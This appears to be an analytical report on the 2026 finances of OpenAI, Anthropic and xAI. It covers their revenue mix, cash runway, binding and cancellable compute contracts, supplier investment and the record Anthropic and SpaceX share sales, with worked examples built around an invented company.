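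OpenAI reports advertising revenue as an annualized run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. The rate reached $1 billion in less than 200 days, with tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). It was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Retailers advertise heavily around that date, so the $2 billion rate is a safer guide to an ordinary month.

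OpenAI's advertising revenue for 2026 will probably be a little under $1 billion, because the annualized rate was below $1 billion until the end of August. OpenAI had reportedly told investors in the spring to expect $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030. It could still recover from a slow start, but the 2030 target is about 50 times the annualized rate before the holidays.

Advertising adds the most revenue from people who will never subscribe. At $2 billion a year in advertising revenue, ChatGPT earns about $1.80 for each of its 1.1 billion free users, but each costs an estimated $5 a year to serve. At $3 billion, it earns $2.70 per user. OpenAI would need about $5.5 billion a year from advertising to break even on free users, which is plausible within a year or two if growth continues. Until then, each new free user adds to the loss unless that person later subscribes.

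Meta's results suggest how much higher advertising revenue could go. More than 3.5 billion people use its apps each day, and at its third-quarter pace it earns about $72 a year from each of them. If OpenAI earned half as much from each free user, it would take in about $40 billion a year from them.

One argument for expecting high ad prices is that people often ask ChatGPT about things they are about to buy. OpenAI cites choosing business software and planning a renovation as examples. Google became rich by selling ads beside such questions.

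Several agencies said publicly in late August that ChatGPT ads were not performing for their clients, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). Some of the first buyers were probably experimenting, and they will stop buying if the ads do not produce sales.

Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, concluded that OpenAI is not simply repeating Google's and Facebook's histories, although it clearly hopes to. One difference is that a page of search results cost far less to produce than a chatbot's answer, so Google could make money from a few cents of advertising per visitor.

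### Sales to businesses and developers

Labs sell to businesses in two main ways. Companies buy seats for their employees, much like consumer subscriptions, or pay for usage through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. API customers pay per token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. A customer whose agents do ten times as much work pays about ten times as much, so revenue grows with usage, unlike with a flat subscription.

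Claude's largest source of revenue in mid-2026 was its API, which has no minimum commitment, according to InterCapital. Some large customers sign contracts for reserved capacity instead, and these contracts have the highest margins.

Anthropic had 11,900 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year when it filed its prospectus, up from 950 at the end of September 2025, Tully reports. But its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or around $8 billion, according to Nolan. Losing one of those five would, on average, cut revenue by about 5%.

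Another 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue this year, about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months, came from customers it later found were breaking its usage rules. Anthropic loses some of this revenue whenever it enforces the rules.

OpenAI's business revenue doubled to about $5 billion in the third quarter. Friar credited coding and cybersecurity tools, and said sales to small and medium-sized companies had grown more in that quarter than in the previous six combined, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026). *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that lower prices also helped. OpenAI had sold relatively little through other companies' clouds because of its contract with Microsoft, but Friar expects such sales to help considerably in 2027.

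The table shows estimates of each lab's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, in billions of dollars. The Anthropic column is based on PitchBook's June estimate, assuming it still held.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | about 4.75 | about 3.4 |
| Advertising | about 0.25 | 0 |
| Businesses and developers | about 5.0 | about 13.6 |
| **Total** | **10.0** | **17.0** |

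The totals are not fully comparable, because the companies count sales through cloud partners differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through Amazon's cloud, and Amazon keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $20 cost. On an equivalent sale through some of its partners, OpenAI would record only $80 of revenue, but the two companies would make the same profit.

Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warned that this makes Anthropic look larger than companies that count only their own share. The accounting difference probably explains only part of the gap. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces. If those partners kept 20% of those sales, OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's third-quarter revenue from $17.0 billion to about $15.4 billion.

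### Which revenue is steadier

Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Harrison Rolfes, who wrote the PitchBook ranking, said in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that the best evidence would be how long customers stay and how long their contracts last. He said the available numbers were "all over the place".

PitchBook estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, meaning that customers who together paid $100 a year ago now pay $140, despite some leaving. It gave Anthropic's revenue the highest quality score of the five labs it ranked, partly because businesses are bound by contracts, while consumers stay only out of habit. But it said it would lower the score substantially if retention excluding Google and Amazon fell below 120%.

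Retention measured during a boom is a poor guide to what customers will do later. Most API customers can also switch to another lab's model with little work, and many already use several.

Business customers seem to move to whichever model is best. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter and grew 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to a period when customers disliked several new Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. That figure may make customers look less loyal than they are, because many are moving from one Claude model to the next, but Anthropic still has to keep releasing models that customers prefer.

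OpenAI had a similar setback in the fourth quarter, after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its own target (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Both consumers and businesses spent less than OpenAI had expected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*), so a weak model can hurt consumer revenue too.

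The $50 billion annual rate is partly a forecast, because OpenAI adds income from current subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. If that rate holds through December, the fourth quarter will bring in about $12.5 billion and the year about $35 billion, which is what OpenAI expects. To reach the roughly $105 billion it forecasts for 2027, OpenAI would need an average rate more than twice as high.

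OpenAI's revenue is probably steadier than Anthropic's over a few months, because tens of millions of people paying about $20 each rarely leave all at once, while a single large customer can leave suddenly. Anthropic's revenue covers much more of its costs and has grown faster, but it would probably also fall faster if a rival had a clearly better model for a year. The comparison is uncertain because neither lab has yet reported a quarter of falling revenue.

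### Whether consumers can pay for a frontier lab

The first argument for consumer revenue is that people keep using a service they open every day and that stores their history, even if a rival's model is slightly better. ChatGPT still added 200 million weekly users in two months, nearly four years after its launch, despite well-funded competitors.

OpenAI's scale also helps, because persuading another 1% of users to subscribe would add 12 million customers. It can earn money from the nine tenths of users who don't subscribe by showing them ads, which is how Meta funds its frontier lab.

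The weakest part of the case is how few users pay. About 11 in 12 ChatGPT users choose the free version, which OpenAI has made more generous. The people most willing to pay have had nearly four years to subscribe, so those who remain may be harder to persuade. But the paying share rose slightly in the third quarter, even as the number of free users grew by 200 million.

Free rivals are a bigger problem. Meta's agent, Muse, is free to use, and Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, according to Newsroom America. Dots launched only for paying users, though Altman said to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday". Google can offer Gemini free as long as its search business covers the cost, and its new Neon model has been gaining market share since late November, as Forlini reports.

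Google and Meta can therefore limit what OpenAI charges even if their own chatbots make no profit. If they gave everyone a good agent for free, OpenAI would have to offer one too, and its cost per free user could rise well above $5 a year. At $10 a year, OpenAI would need about $11 billion a year in advertising revenue to break even on free users, more than five times the rate before the holidays.

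Consumer revenue can probably pay for a chatbot, but it is far from enough to pay for a frontier lab. At current rates, subscriptions and ads would leave OpenAI about $11 billion a year after the cost of serving its users, and the company spent $23.5 billion in the third quarter alone. If OpenAI's advertising revenue per user reached half of Meta's, the extra money would cover about 70% of its current operating loss. The rest would have to come from more subscribers, business customers or lower spending on research.

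## Compute commitments and how long the labs' cash will last

How long a lab's cash lasts depends on how far its spending exceeds its revenue. Labs fix much of their spending years ahead by signing contracts for compute.

### The runway formula

For a company that burns cash at a steady rate:

*runway in years = money available ÷ cash burn per year*

The money available is cash, investments that the company can sell quickly, and any credit line it has not yet used.

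A lab's burn is rarely steady. Larch, the invented company, has $250 million, enough for two and a half years at its present burn. If its burn grew by half each year, Larch would spend $100 million in the first year and $150 million in the second, so its money would last only two years. The cash of a growing company lasts until its expected burn, added up year by year, reaches the money available.

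Future burn is hard to forecast because it is the difference between two larger numbers, spending and revenue. Suppose Larch expects revenue of $100 million and spending of $200 million. If revenue comes in 10% low, burn rises from $100 million to $110 million. If Larch grows and expects revenue of $1,000 million and spending of $1,100 million, its planned burn is still $100 million, but a 10% revenue shortfall doubles it. OpenAI's planned burn for the next few years is similarly sensitive to revenue.

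### OpenAI's forecast to 2030

OpenAI forecast its finances to the end of 2030 in a presentation it prepared in July 2026 for a computing deal. The Financial Times obtained the presentation, and 鲍 (2026) reported the main figures in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*. OpenAI expected revenue to grow from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. The table shows the five-year totals in billions of dollars. The third and fifth rows are calculated from the others.

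| 2026 to 2030 | Total |
|---|---|
| Revenue | about 840 |
| Cash burn | 278 |
| **Everything OpenAI would pay out** | **about 1,118** |
| Compute and infrastructure | about 856 |
| **Everything except compute** | **about 262** |

The $262 billion for everything except compute looks tight. It averages $52 billion a year, and in the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI was already spending at an annual rate of roughly $34 billion on salaries, marketing, data and other non-compute costs. To stay within the budget, these costs could grow by only about 22% a year, while revenue would have to grow by 77% a year. A lab with few employees relative to its revenue might manage that. But the $262 billion also has to cover any share of revenue that OpenAI still owes Microsoft, which grows with sales.

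The revenue total also depends on especially fast growth in the next year or two, because growing at a steady rate from $36 billion to $350 billion would bring in only about $760 billion over the five years. OpenAI expects revenue of about $105 billion in 2027, which fits that pattern, but its annualized revenue was flat in October and November 2026.

If revenue came in 25% below plan and spending did not change, OpenAI would receive $210 billion less and burn about $488 billion instead of $278 billion. Each percentage point of missing revenue adds $8.4 billion to the burn. To avoid burning more, OpenAI would have to cut its compute spending by about a quarter. A shortfall of this size is quite possible, since OpenAI was about 20% below its own revenue target at the end of November. According to 鲍, it has also cut prices sharply to compete with Anthropic and with open-weight models, which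 anyone can download and run. So revenue could miss the plan even if customers used as much AI as OpenAI expected.

The $488 billion figure is somewhat pessimistic, because a lab with fewer customers needs less inference. However, OpenAI could save money on inference only if its contracts let it buy less computing.

### How the forecast has moved

OpenAI has revised its forecasts several times in 2026. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

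| Date of forecast | What OpenAI expected | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February | Compute to 2030 | about 600 |
| March | Cash burn in 2026 | about 14 |
| May | Cash burn, 2026 to 2030 | about 305 |
| July | Cash burn, 2026 to 2030 | 278 |
| July | Compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 | about 856 |
| Before December | Cash burn in 2026 | about 25 |
| December | Cash burn in 2026 | 45 |
| December | Cash burn in 2027 | 40 |

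The March figure is the projection PitchBook cited. The $25 billion figure is an inference from The Information's report that OpenAI now expects to burn about 80% more cash than it had forecast.

Between May and July the forecast for OpenAI's cash burn fell by $27 billion, even though the July compute figure was 43% higher than February's. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI told investors in February its compute bill would be around $600bn*, explains that partners finance much of the construction. A cloud company borrows money, builds a data centre and fills it with chips, and OpenAI pays rent over many years. The construction costs appear in the cloud company's cash flow, so OpenAI's burn can fall while its future bills grow. Stan also warns that the February figure covered only compute, while the July figure included infrastructure, so part of the increase may come from the change in definition.

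If the $856 billion includes money that partners spend, OpenAI would have more than $262 billion for its other costs, so the plan would be less tight than it looks. But its bills after 2030 would be larger.

The December revision makes the five-year forecast less believable. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects to burn $45bn in cash this year, The Information reports*, notes that spending sped up in the second half of the year. The current year is usually the easiest for a company to predict, yet OpenAI underestimated its 2026 cash burn by about $20 billion. If the July total assumed the lower burn for 2026 and nothing else changed, the five-year figure would now be close to $300 billion, about where it stood in May.

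### How long OpenAI's money will last

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. At the burn rate it expected in September, that money would run out in 2028 at the earliest, according to 鲍.

The newer figures give a similar date. OpenAI probably burned about $36 billion between April and the end of 2026, which would leave $86 billion of the March money. It plans to spend about $145 billion in 2027, which is its expected revenue plus its expected burn. If it then kept to the July total, it would burn about $64 billion a year from 2028 to 2030.

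The table shows what happens if OpenAI spends as planned in 2027 but revenue differs from its forecast. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Revenue in 2027 | Burn in 2027 | Left at the end of 2027 | March money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 (OpenAI's forecast) | 40 | 46 | September 2028 |
| 79 (25% lower) | 66 | 20 | April 2028 |
| 70 (twice the 2026 figure) | 75 | 11 | March 2028 |
| 50 (no growth from November 2026) | 95 | 0 | November 2027 |

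The second and third dates are probably too late, because weak revenue in 2027 would probably raise the burn in 2028 too. The table also assumes that investors paid the whole $122 billion at once. But it leaves out any cash OpenAI held before March and any money it raises from now on. The $20 billion OpenAI is now trying to raise would add about four months at the 2028 burn rate.

OpenAI would surely cut its spending before reaching the situation in the last row, but the table shows how little time it would have. Even by its own forecast, OpenAI has to raise a large sum by mid-2028, and most companies try to raise money at least a year before they need it.

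### Anthropic's cash and its bills

Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131 billion, as Mowshowitz points out. It had used about $10 billion of its investors' money, an amount OpenAI burns in less than three months.

On 30 September Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and an unused credit line of $14.8 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The November share sale raised about $117.6 billion before fees. The cash, investments and sale proceeds add up to about $250 billion, excluding the credit line.

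Anthropic had free cash flow of around $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026, after capital spending of only $482 million, according to Tully. Its operations brought in $6.57 billion over the first nine months of the year, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026), which implies about $2.6 billion in cash from operations in the third quarter. The operating loss for that quarter included large non-cash charges.

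Anthropic's cash and short-term investments rose by only about $0.2 billion over the same three months, so about $2.4 billion went out in other ways. Some of that probably paid for equipment, because the company has begun to buy chips and fit out some data centres itself, which takes much more capital than renting finished capacity.

A company with positive free cash flow is not running out of cash, so it has no runway to calculate. Anthropic's position depends on whether its revenue stays ahead of its agreed payments. In its 2 November filing, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in future commitments, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Eight days later it raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the payment schedule, which the table shows in billions of dollars.

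| Period | Payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | about 449 | 30 |

Half of the payments fall after 2030, so comparing the total with one year's revenue makes the commitments look worse than they are. The first two rows matter more. The payments due in the first 12 months are slightly larger than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and nearly 80% larger than a year of compute costs at that quarter's rate. Payments then rise by another two thirds.

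Anthropic's other cash costs are about $18 billion a year. If its revenue stayed flat at $68 billion a year, it would burn about $21 billion in the first year and $67 billion a year after that, and its $250 billion would last until about the end of 2030. If revenue instead fell by half and stayed there, the money would run out around September 2029.

These dates assume that Anthropic pays every commitment on schedule and buys no other computing. Google and Amazon have also agreed to provide up to $35 billion more, but Google can hold back its part if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which is when Anthropic would need the money most.

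Anthropic would need about $135 billion a year in revenue to pay its bills from 2028 to 2030, if its other costs stayed the same. That is twice its third-quarter rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, argues that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its spending. That is reasonable if Anthropic keeps hiring, keeps buying more compute and wants a profit, but it needs closer to $135 billion to stay solvent. Its revenue is likely to double again after the past year's growth, despite the third-quarter slowdown.

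Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic has to arrange computing years before it knows how much revenue the computing will produce. If it buys too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it buys too much, it could be unable to pay. It therefore plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile of its forecasts.

This rule is sensible, but it leaves about a one in ten chance of something worse and works only if the forecasts are good. Anthropic has very little history to base them on. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025.

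Anthropic's compute commitments far exceed what its customers have promised to spend. As of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic has been offering businesses lower prices in return for multi-year contracts with minimum spending, which would pass some of the risk on to them.

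### What a compute contract obliges a lab to pay

A compute commitment is a signed agreement to buy computing capacity in future years. The strictest commitments require payment whether or not the lab uses the capacity. If Larch promises to spend at least $50 million with a cloud company but uses only $30 million of computing, it still has to pay the other $20 million.

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon work this way, and its contract with Microsoft also has a minimum that does not depend on usage. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) compares the terms of these contracts with those of the SpaceX agreements. The amounts below are in billions of dollars, updated from the November filing.

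| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
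| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from January and March 2027 |

The minimum commitments to the three cloud companies total $276.2 billion, which Sean calculates is worth roughly $34 billion a year to them. The Google minimum rose by almost $7 billion in the week between Anthropic's first filing and its amendment.

A lab usually starts paying for capacity when the supplier delivers it. Anthropic signed its contract with Microsoft in November 2025 and began paying a year later. Late delivery lets a lab keep its cash longer, but it can also leave the lab unable to serve customers or force it to rent capacity at short notice, which raised Anthropic's costs in the third quarter.

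Some contracts run much longer than the chips will last. TeraWulf, a data-centre company, has recorded a 20-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts at a Kentucky site, with delivery in 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Such leases probably explain much of the $449 billion due after 2030. They cost less per year than chips, but the tenant will have to replace the equipment in the buildings several times.

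The SpaceX agreements commit Anthropic to far less than the Google contract does, although they appear almost as large. In May, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, with either side free to cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October the companies had raised the monthly price to about $3.1 billion at full delivery.

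If Anthropic gives notice on both agreements as early as it can, it will pay for one until early April 2027 and for the other until the end of May. It will owe at most about $25 billion from October 2026 onward, about a fifth of the headline amount.

SpaceX has the same right to end the agreements. Musk wrote in May, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." If SpaceX ended them in early 2027, Anthropic would lose the capacity before some of its replacements were ready.

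About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in AI commitments comes from agreements that have termination rights or depend on conditions the supplier has not yet met. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) lists financing, facilities and regulatory approval among the conditions. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda does not secure a lease on its building, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). Another supplier, Nscale, has promised only to use its best efforts to find financing.

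Only $4.3 billion of the conditional payments fall due in the year to September 2027, so these agreements give Anthropic almost no relief in the first year. They could reduce its bills by a quarter or more later. The relief is most likely to come when lenders have turned against AI and suppliers cannot find financing, and Anthropic would then find it harder to raise money too.

The $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price. Most of that is for Google's own AI chips, with delivery between 2028 and 2031.

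Some contracts let a lab postpone payment. Anthropic has about $161 billion of five-year leases, through the chip company Broadcom, for computers built on Google's chips (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Broadcom also lends Anthropic money to pay the rent. The interest compounds instead of falling due in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo 2026). At 9%, borrowing $1 billion for rent leaves a debt of $1.54 billion after five years.

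Deferring rent is a form of borrowing that lengthens a lab's runway now but shortens it later. A lab that relied on it heavily could report little cash burn while its debts grew quickly, so comparisons of labs' cash burn need to account for how much rent each has deferred.

A lab with spare computing capacity may be able to rent it out. Musk's xAI built the Colossus data centres to train Grok, and SpaceX now leases all of the first one, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, to Anthropic. In June the price for about 325,000 chips was $1.25 billion a month, or about $5.30 per chip per hour.

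SpaceX owns its chips, so it can choose who rents them. A lab that rents computing from a cloud company usually needs that company's permission to sublet it. The lab also needs a customer, and the price it gets will depend on how many other labs are subletting at the same time.

### Announced deals and binding ones

Companies often announce AI deals before signing a final contract. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI built data centres. The plan was based on a letter of intent, which did not oblige either company to complete the deal.

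OpenAI's announced totals have also changed a lot. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The figures cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable, but OpenAI could not have changed its plans so much if all its earlier deals had been as strict as Anthropic's contract with Amazon.

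OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing in June and has since delayed it, so the terms of its contracts are not public. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the $856 billion it is obliged to spend and how much it only plans to spend. If most of it is optional, OpenAI could build less if revenue were weak, and the $488 billion burn would be very unlikely. If most of it is binding, OpenAI's cash will last less time than the 2027 table suggests, because the company could not slow its spending if revenue fell short. A public prospectus would settle this, as Anthropic's largely did for its own commitments.

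### xAI's spending inside SpaceX

xAI has no separate accounts since SpaceX bought it. The best available guide is the AI segment's capital spending, $16.44 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of it pays for data centres that SpaceX rents to others, so the figure overstates how much equipment xAI needs for Grok. It also leaves out salaries, electricity and other running costs, which appear elsewhere.

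Much of the segment's revenue appears to come from a competitor. SpaceX reported that one unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its $14.6 billion total revenue that quarter, or about $5.0 billion. Bloomberg reported that the customer is Anthropic, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the same three months. If the report is right, Anthropic provided about two thirds of the AI segment's $7.56 billion revenue.

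The table shows how long SpaceX's $51.3 billion of cash would cover the gap between AI capital spending and AI revenue. Quarterly amounts are in billions of dollars. It excludes the AI segment's running costs, which would shorten the time, and the satellite business's profits, which would lengthen it.

| Anthropic's payments | AI revenue | Capital spending | Gap | Quarters of cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
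| None | 2.5 | 16.4 | 13.9 | 3.7 |
| 5.0, as in the third quarter | 7.6 | 16.4 | 8.9 | 5.8 |
| 9.3, the full contract rate | 11.8 | 16.4 | 4.6 | 11 |

If Anthropic paid in full, SpaceX could keep building at this pace for roughly three times as long without new money. Anthropic says it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, and Cape Fear Advisors expects it to drop the SpaceX agreements first. SpaceX told US regulators in June that it could easily find other customers for the chips because frontier computing was scarce, or use them for its own models. Using them for Grok would bring in no rent.

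## Where the capital comes from and how much there is

A company that spends more on AI than its customers pay can cover the difference by selling shares, borrowing, or renting equipment that someone else borrowed money to buy. Investors supplied record sums in all of these ways in 2026. The table gives a rough size for each source, but the rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. Nvidia's purchase of OpenAI shares, for example, is both private funding and supplier investment.

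| Source | Approximate size | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Private funding rounds (venture funds and others) | over $200 billion in 2025 | AI companies of all sizes |
| Sovereign wealth funds | about $66 billion in 2025 | AI and other digital businesses |
| Suppliers investing in their customers | at least $106 billion promised in 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Public share sales | $179 billion in 2026 | SpaceX and Anthropic |
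| Hyperscalers' bonds | $228–296 billion in 2026 | The hyperscalers themselves |
| Private data-centre deals | roughly $130 billion a year | Data-centre builders |
| Future leases, orders and guarantees | over $3 trillion, spread over many years | Data-centre builders and chip makers |

### Venture, growth and sovereign funds

Venture capital funds buy shares in young private companies and expect a few big successes to pay for many failures. Growth funds do the same with larger, older companies. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) put funding for AI companies at more than $200 billion in 2025, half of everything technology companies raised.

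Venture funds have little room to shift more of their money into AI. The investment bank William Blair estimates that AI deals already make up nearly two thirds of venture investment by value, and that ten companies received 41% of all US venture money. Venture funding of AI can't grow much further unless the funds raise more money.

The largest labs have also become too expensive for the usual venture strategy. A venture fund hopes its best investments will return ten times their cost or more. OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so a tenfold return would require a value of $12.5 trillion, more than twice Nvidia's at its peak in October. William Blair reports that traditional venture funds are increasingly turning to much younger AI companies, which helps new labs more than it helps OpenAI.

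Investors often stop funding labs that fall behind. S&P Global reviewed the 14 leading generative AI start-ups of early 2024 and found that nine had stalled, judging by their valuations. Three of the ten best funded had gone bankrupt, lost their staff to a bigger company or survived only in a much reduced form. Anthropic, meanwhile, had closed 15 funding rounds in four years.

Large asset managers that normally buy public shares also invest in late private funding rounds. They bring far more money than venture funds, but they compare a private lab's price with the prices of similar public companies. William Blair describes them as less willing to accept valuations that depend on a good story.

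Sovereign wealth funds invest a country's savings, often from oil and gas. The data firm Global SWF estimated that state-owned investors put about $66 billion into AI and digital technology in 2025, much of it outside the frontier labs. These funds can wait a long time for a profit and tolerate short-term price falls better than other investors. Many want benefits for their own country, such as data centres or early access to technology, which a lab may be unable or unwilling to provide. Foreign ownership of a leading American lab can also face political objections in the United States.

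Government programmes that support national AI developers are tiny by comparison. S&P Global lists a South Korean programme worth $390 million and an Indian one worth $1.25 billion. At its 2026 rate of cash burn, OpenAI would use up the Korean money in about three days and the Indian money in about ten days.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Chip makers and cloud companies buy shares in the labs that buy their products. Here is how such a deal works for Larch, the invented company:

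1. A chip maker pays Larch $50 million for new shares.
2. Larch spends the $50 million on the chip maker's chips.
3. The chips cost $15 million to make, so the chip maker records $50 million of revenue and $35 million of gross profit.
4. The chip maker has $15 million less cash than before and owns $50 million of Larch shares.

In effect, Larch has paid for its chips in shares. If Larch fails, the chip maker loses $15 million of cash, while a pension fund that bought the same shares would lose $50 million. A supplier can therefore back a riskier lab, or pay more for its shares.

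This advantage depends on the chip maker having chips to spare. When chips are scarce, it could have sold them to someone else for $50 million, so the shares cost it that full amount. Investing in customers costs a supplier least when other demand is weak, which is also when its reported sales are most misleading.

The largest deals of this kind are now bigger than most countries' AI budgets. In OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion, and both sell computing products to OpenAI. Amazon's last $35 billion depended on OpenAI meeting certain conditions, so some of the money may not have arrived yet. Seven companies invested $26 billion in Anthropic in November, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip maker AMD among them.

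Critics call these deals circular. S&P Global argues that they inflate the technology giants' earnings and concentrate risk in a small group of companies. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) summarizes a related concern from the Bank of England, that the same large firm can be an investor, customer and supplier at once, and that complicated financing can hide who would bear the losses. Funding can also fall quickly. If the chip maker stopped buying Larch's shares, Larch would buy fewer chips, and the chip maker would then have less money to invest in other labs.

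Defenders reply that the suppliers have large revenues of their own and know their customers well. A chip maker knows how many chips a lab has ordered and whether it pays on time, and a cloud company can see how busy the machines are. In November, Nvidia raised its 2027 revenue outlook and reported runaway demand (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*).

Suppliers have good information, but they also profit from a lab's purchases, which gives them a reason to invest that is unrelated to the lab's value. A supplier paying $83 for an Anthropic share is therefore weaker evidence of the share's worth than a pension fund paying the same price would be.

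The best test of how much a lab depends on outside funding is the share of its spending that customers cover. In the third quarter of 2026, customers paid for about 97 cents of each dollar Anthropic spent and about 43 cents of each dollar OpenAI spent. Supplier money is a useful extra for Anthropic, but OpenAI would have to shrink a great deal without it or similar funding. The 97 cents slightly overstates Anthropic's independence from investors, because some of its customers are start-ups spending their own investors' money.

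### The two record share sales

Until 2026, the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) was Saudi Aramco's in 2019, which raised $29.4 billion. SpaceX and Anthropic each raised about three times as much within six months.

SpaceX sold shares at $135 in June, at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. It raised $75 billion, and the banks running the sale then used their option to sell more shares, bringing the total to $85.7 billion. Buyers were also paying for rockets and satellite internet, so the sale is weaker evidence of investors' demand for AI than Anthropic's is.

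Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares for $70 to $78 each. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that it ultimately offered about 980 million at $83, for a total of $81.3 billion. The banks' option to buy more shares raised the public sale to $93.5 billion. Including the strategic partners' money, Anthropic itself received about $117.6 billion. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, it gave up only about 8% of the company.

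The price was far higher than most people would have predicted at the start of the year. In February, S&P Global cited projected listing valuations of $300 billion for Anthropic and $1 trillion for OpenAI. Analysts disagreed about whether $1.5 trillion was fair. Inquisitr quotes a portfolio manager at NewEdge Wealth who considered $1.2 trillion to $1.4 trillion reasonable, and a Morningstar analyst who valued the shares at $92. Kathleen Brooks of the broker XTB said such a valuation was more typical of a mature company with a long record of strong results.

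Anthropic reserved up to a fifth of the shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Institutions bought most of the rest. The strategic partners bought their non-voting shares separately, at the same price. An unnamed early investor told the BBC that orders reached ten times the number of shares on offer. Those orders would total more than $600 billion, but investors may not have had that much ready to spend, because buyers in a popular sale often ask for many more shares than they want, expecting to receive only a fraction.

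Both stocks have since swung widely and fallen below their offer prices at some point.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $135 | $83 |
| Highest price | above $225 | $124.17 (4 December) |
| Low point | about $113 or less (early September) | $73.85 (late November) |
| Recent price | $134.72 (30 October) | $114.44 (morning of 4 December) |

SpaceX shares first fell below their offer price on 15 July. The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026) attributes the fall to profit-taking, doubts about the valuation, and concern about a $25 billion bond sale for AI and other infrastructure. Another source of pressure is the expiry on 6 August of a lockup that had barred many existing shareholders from selling, which could more than quadruple the number of shares available to trade (Brown, 2026, *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO, spiked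 above $225*).

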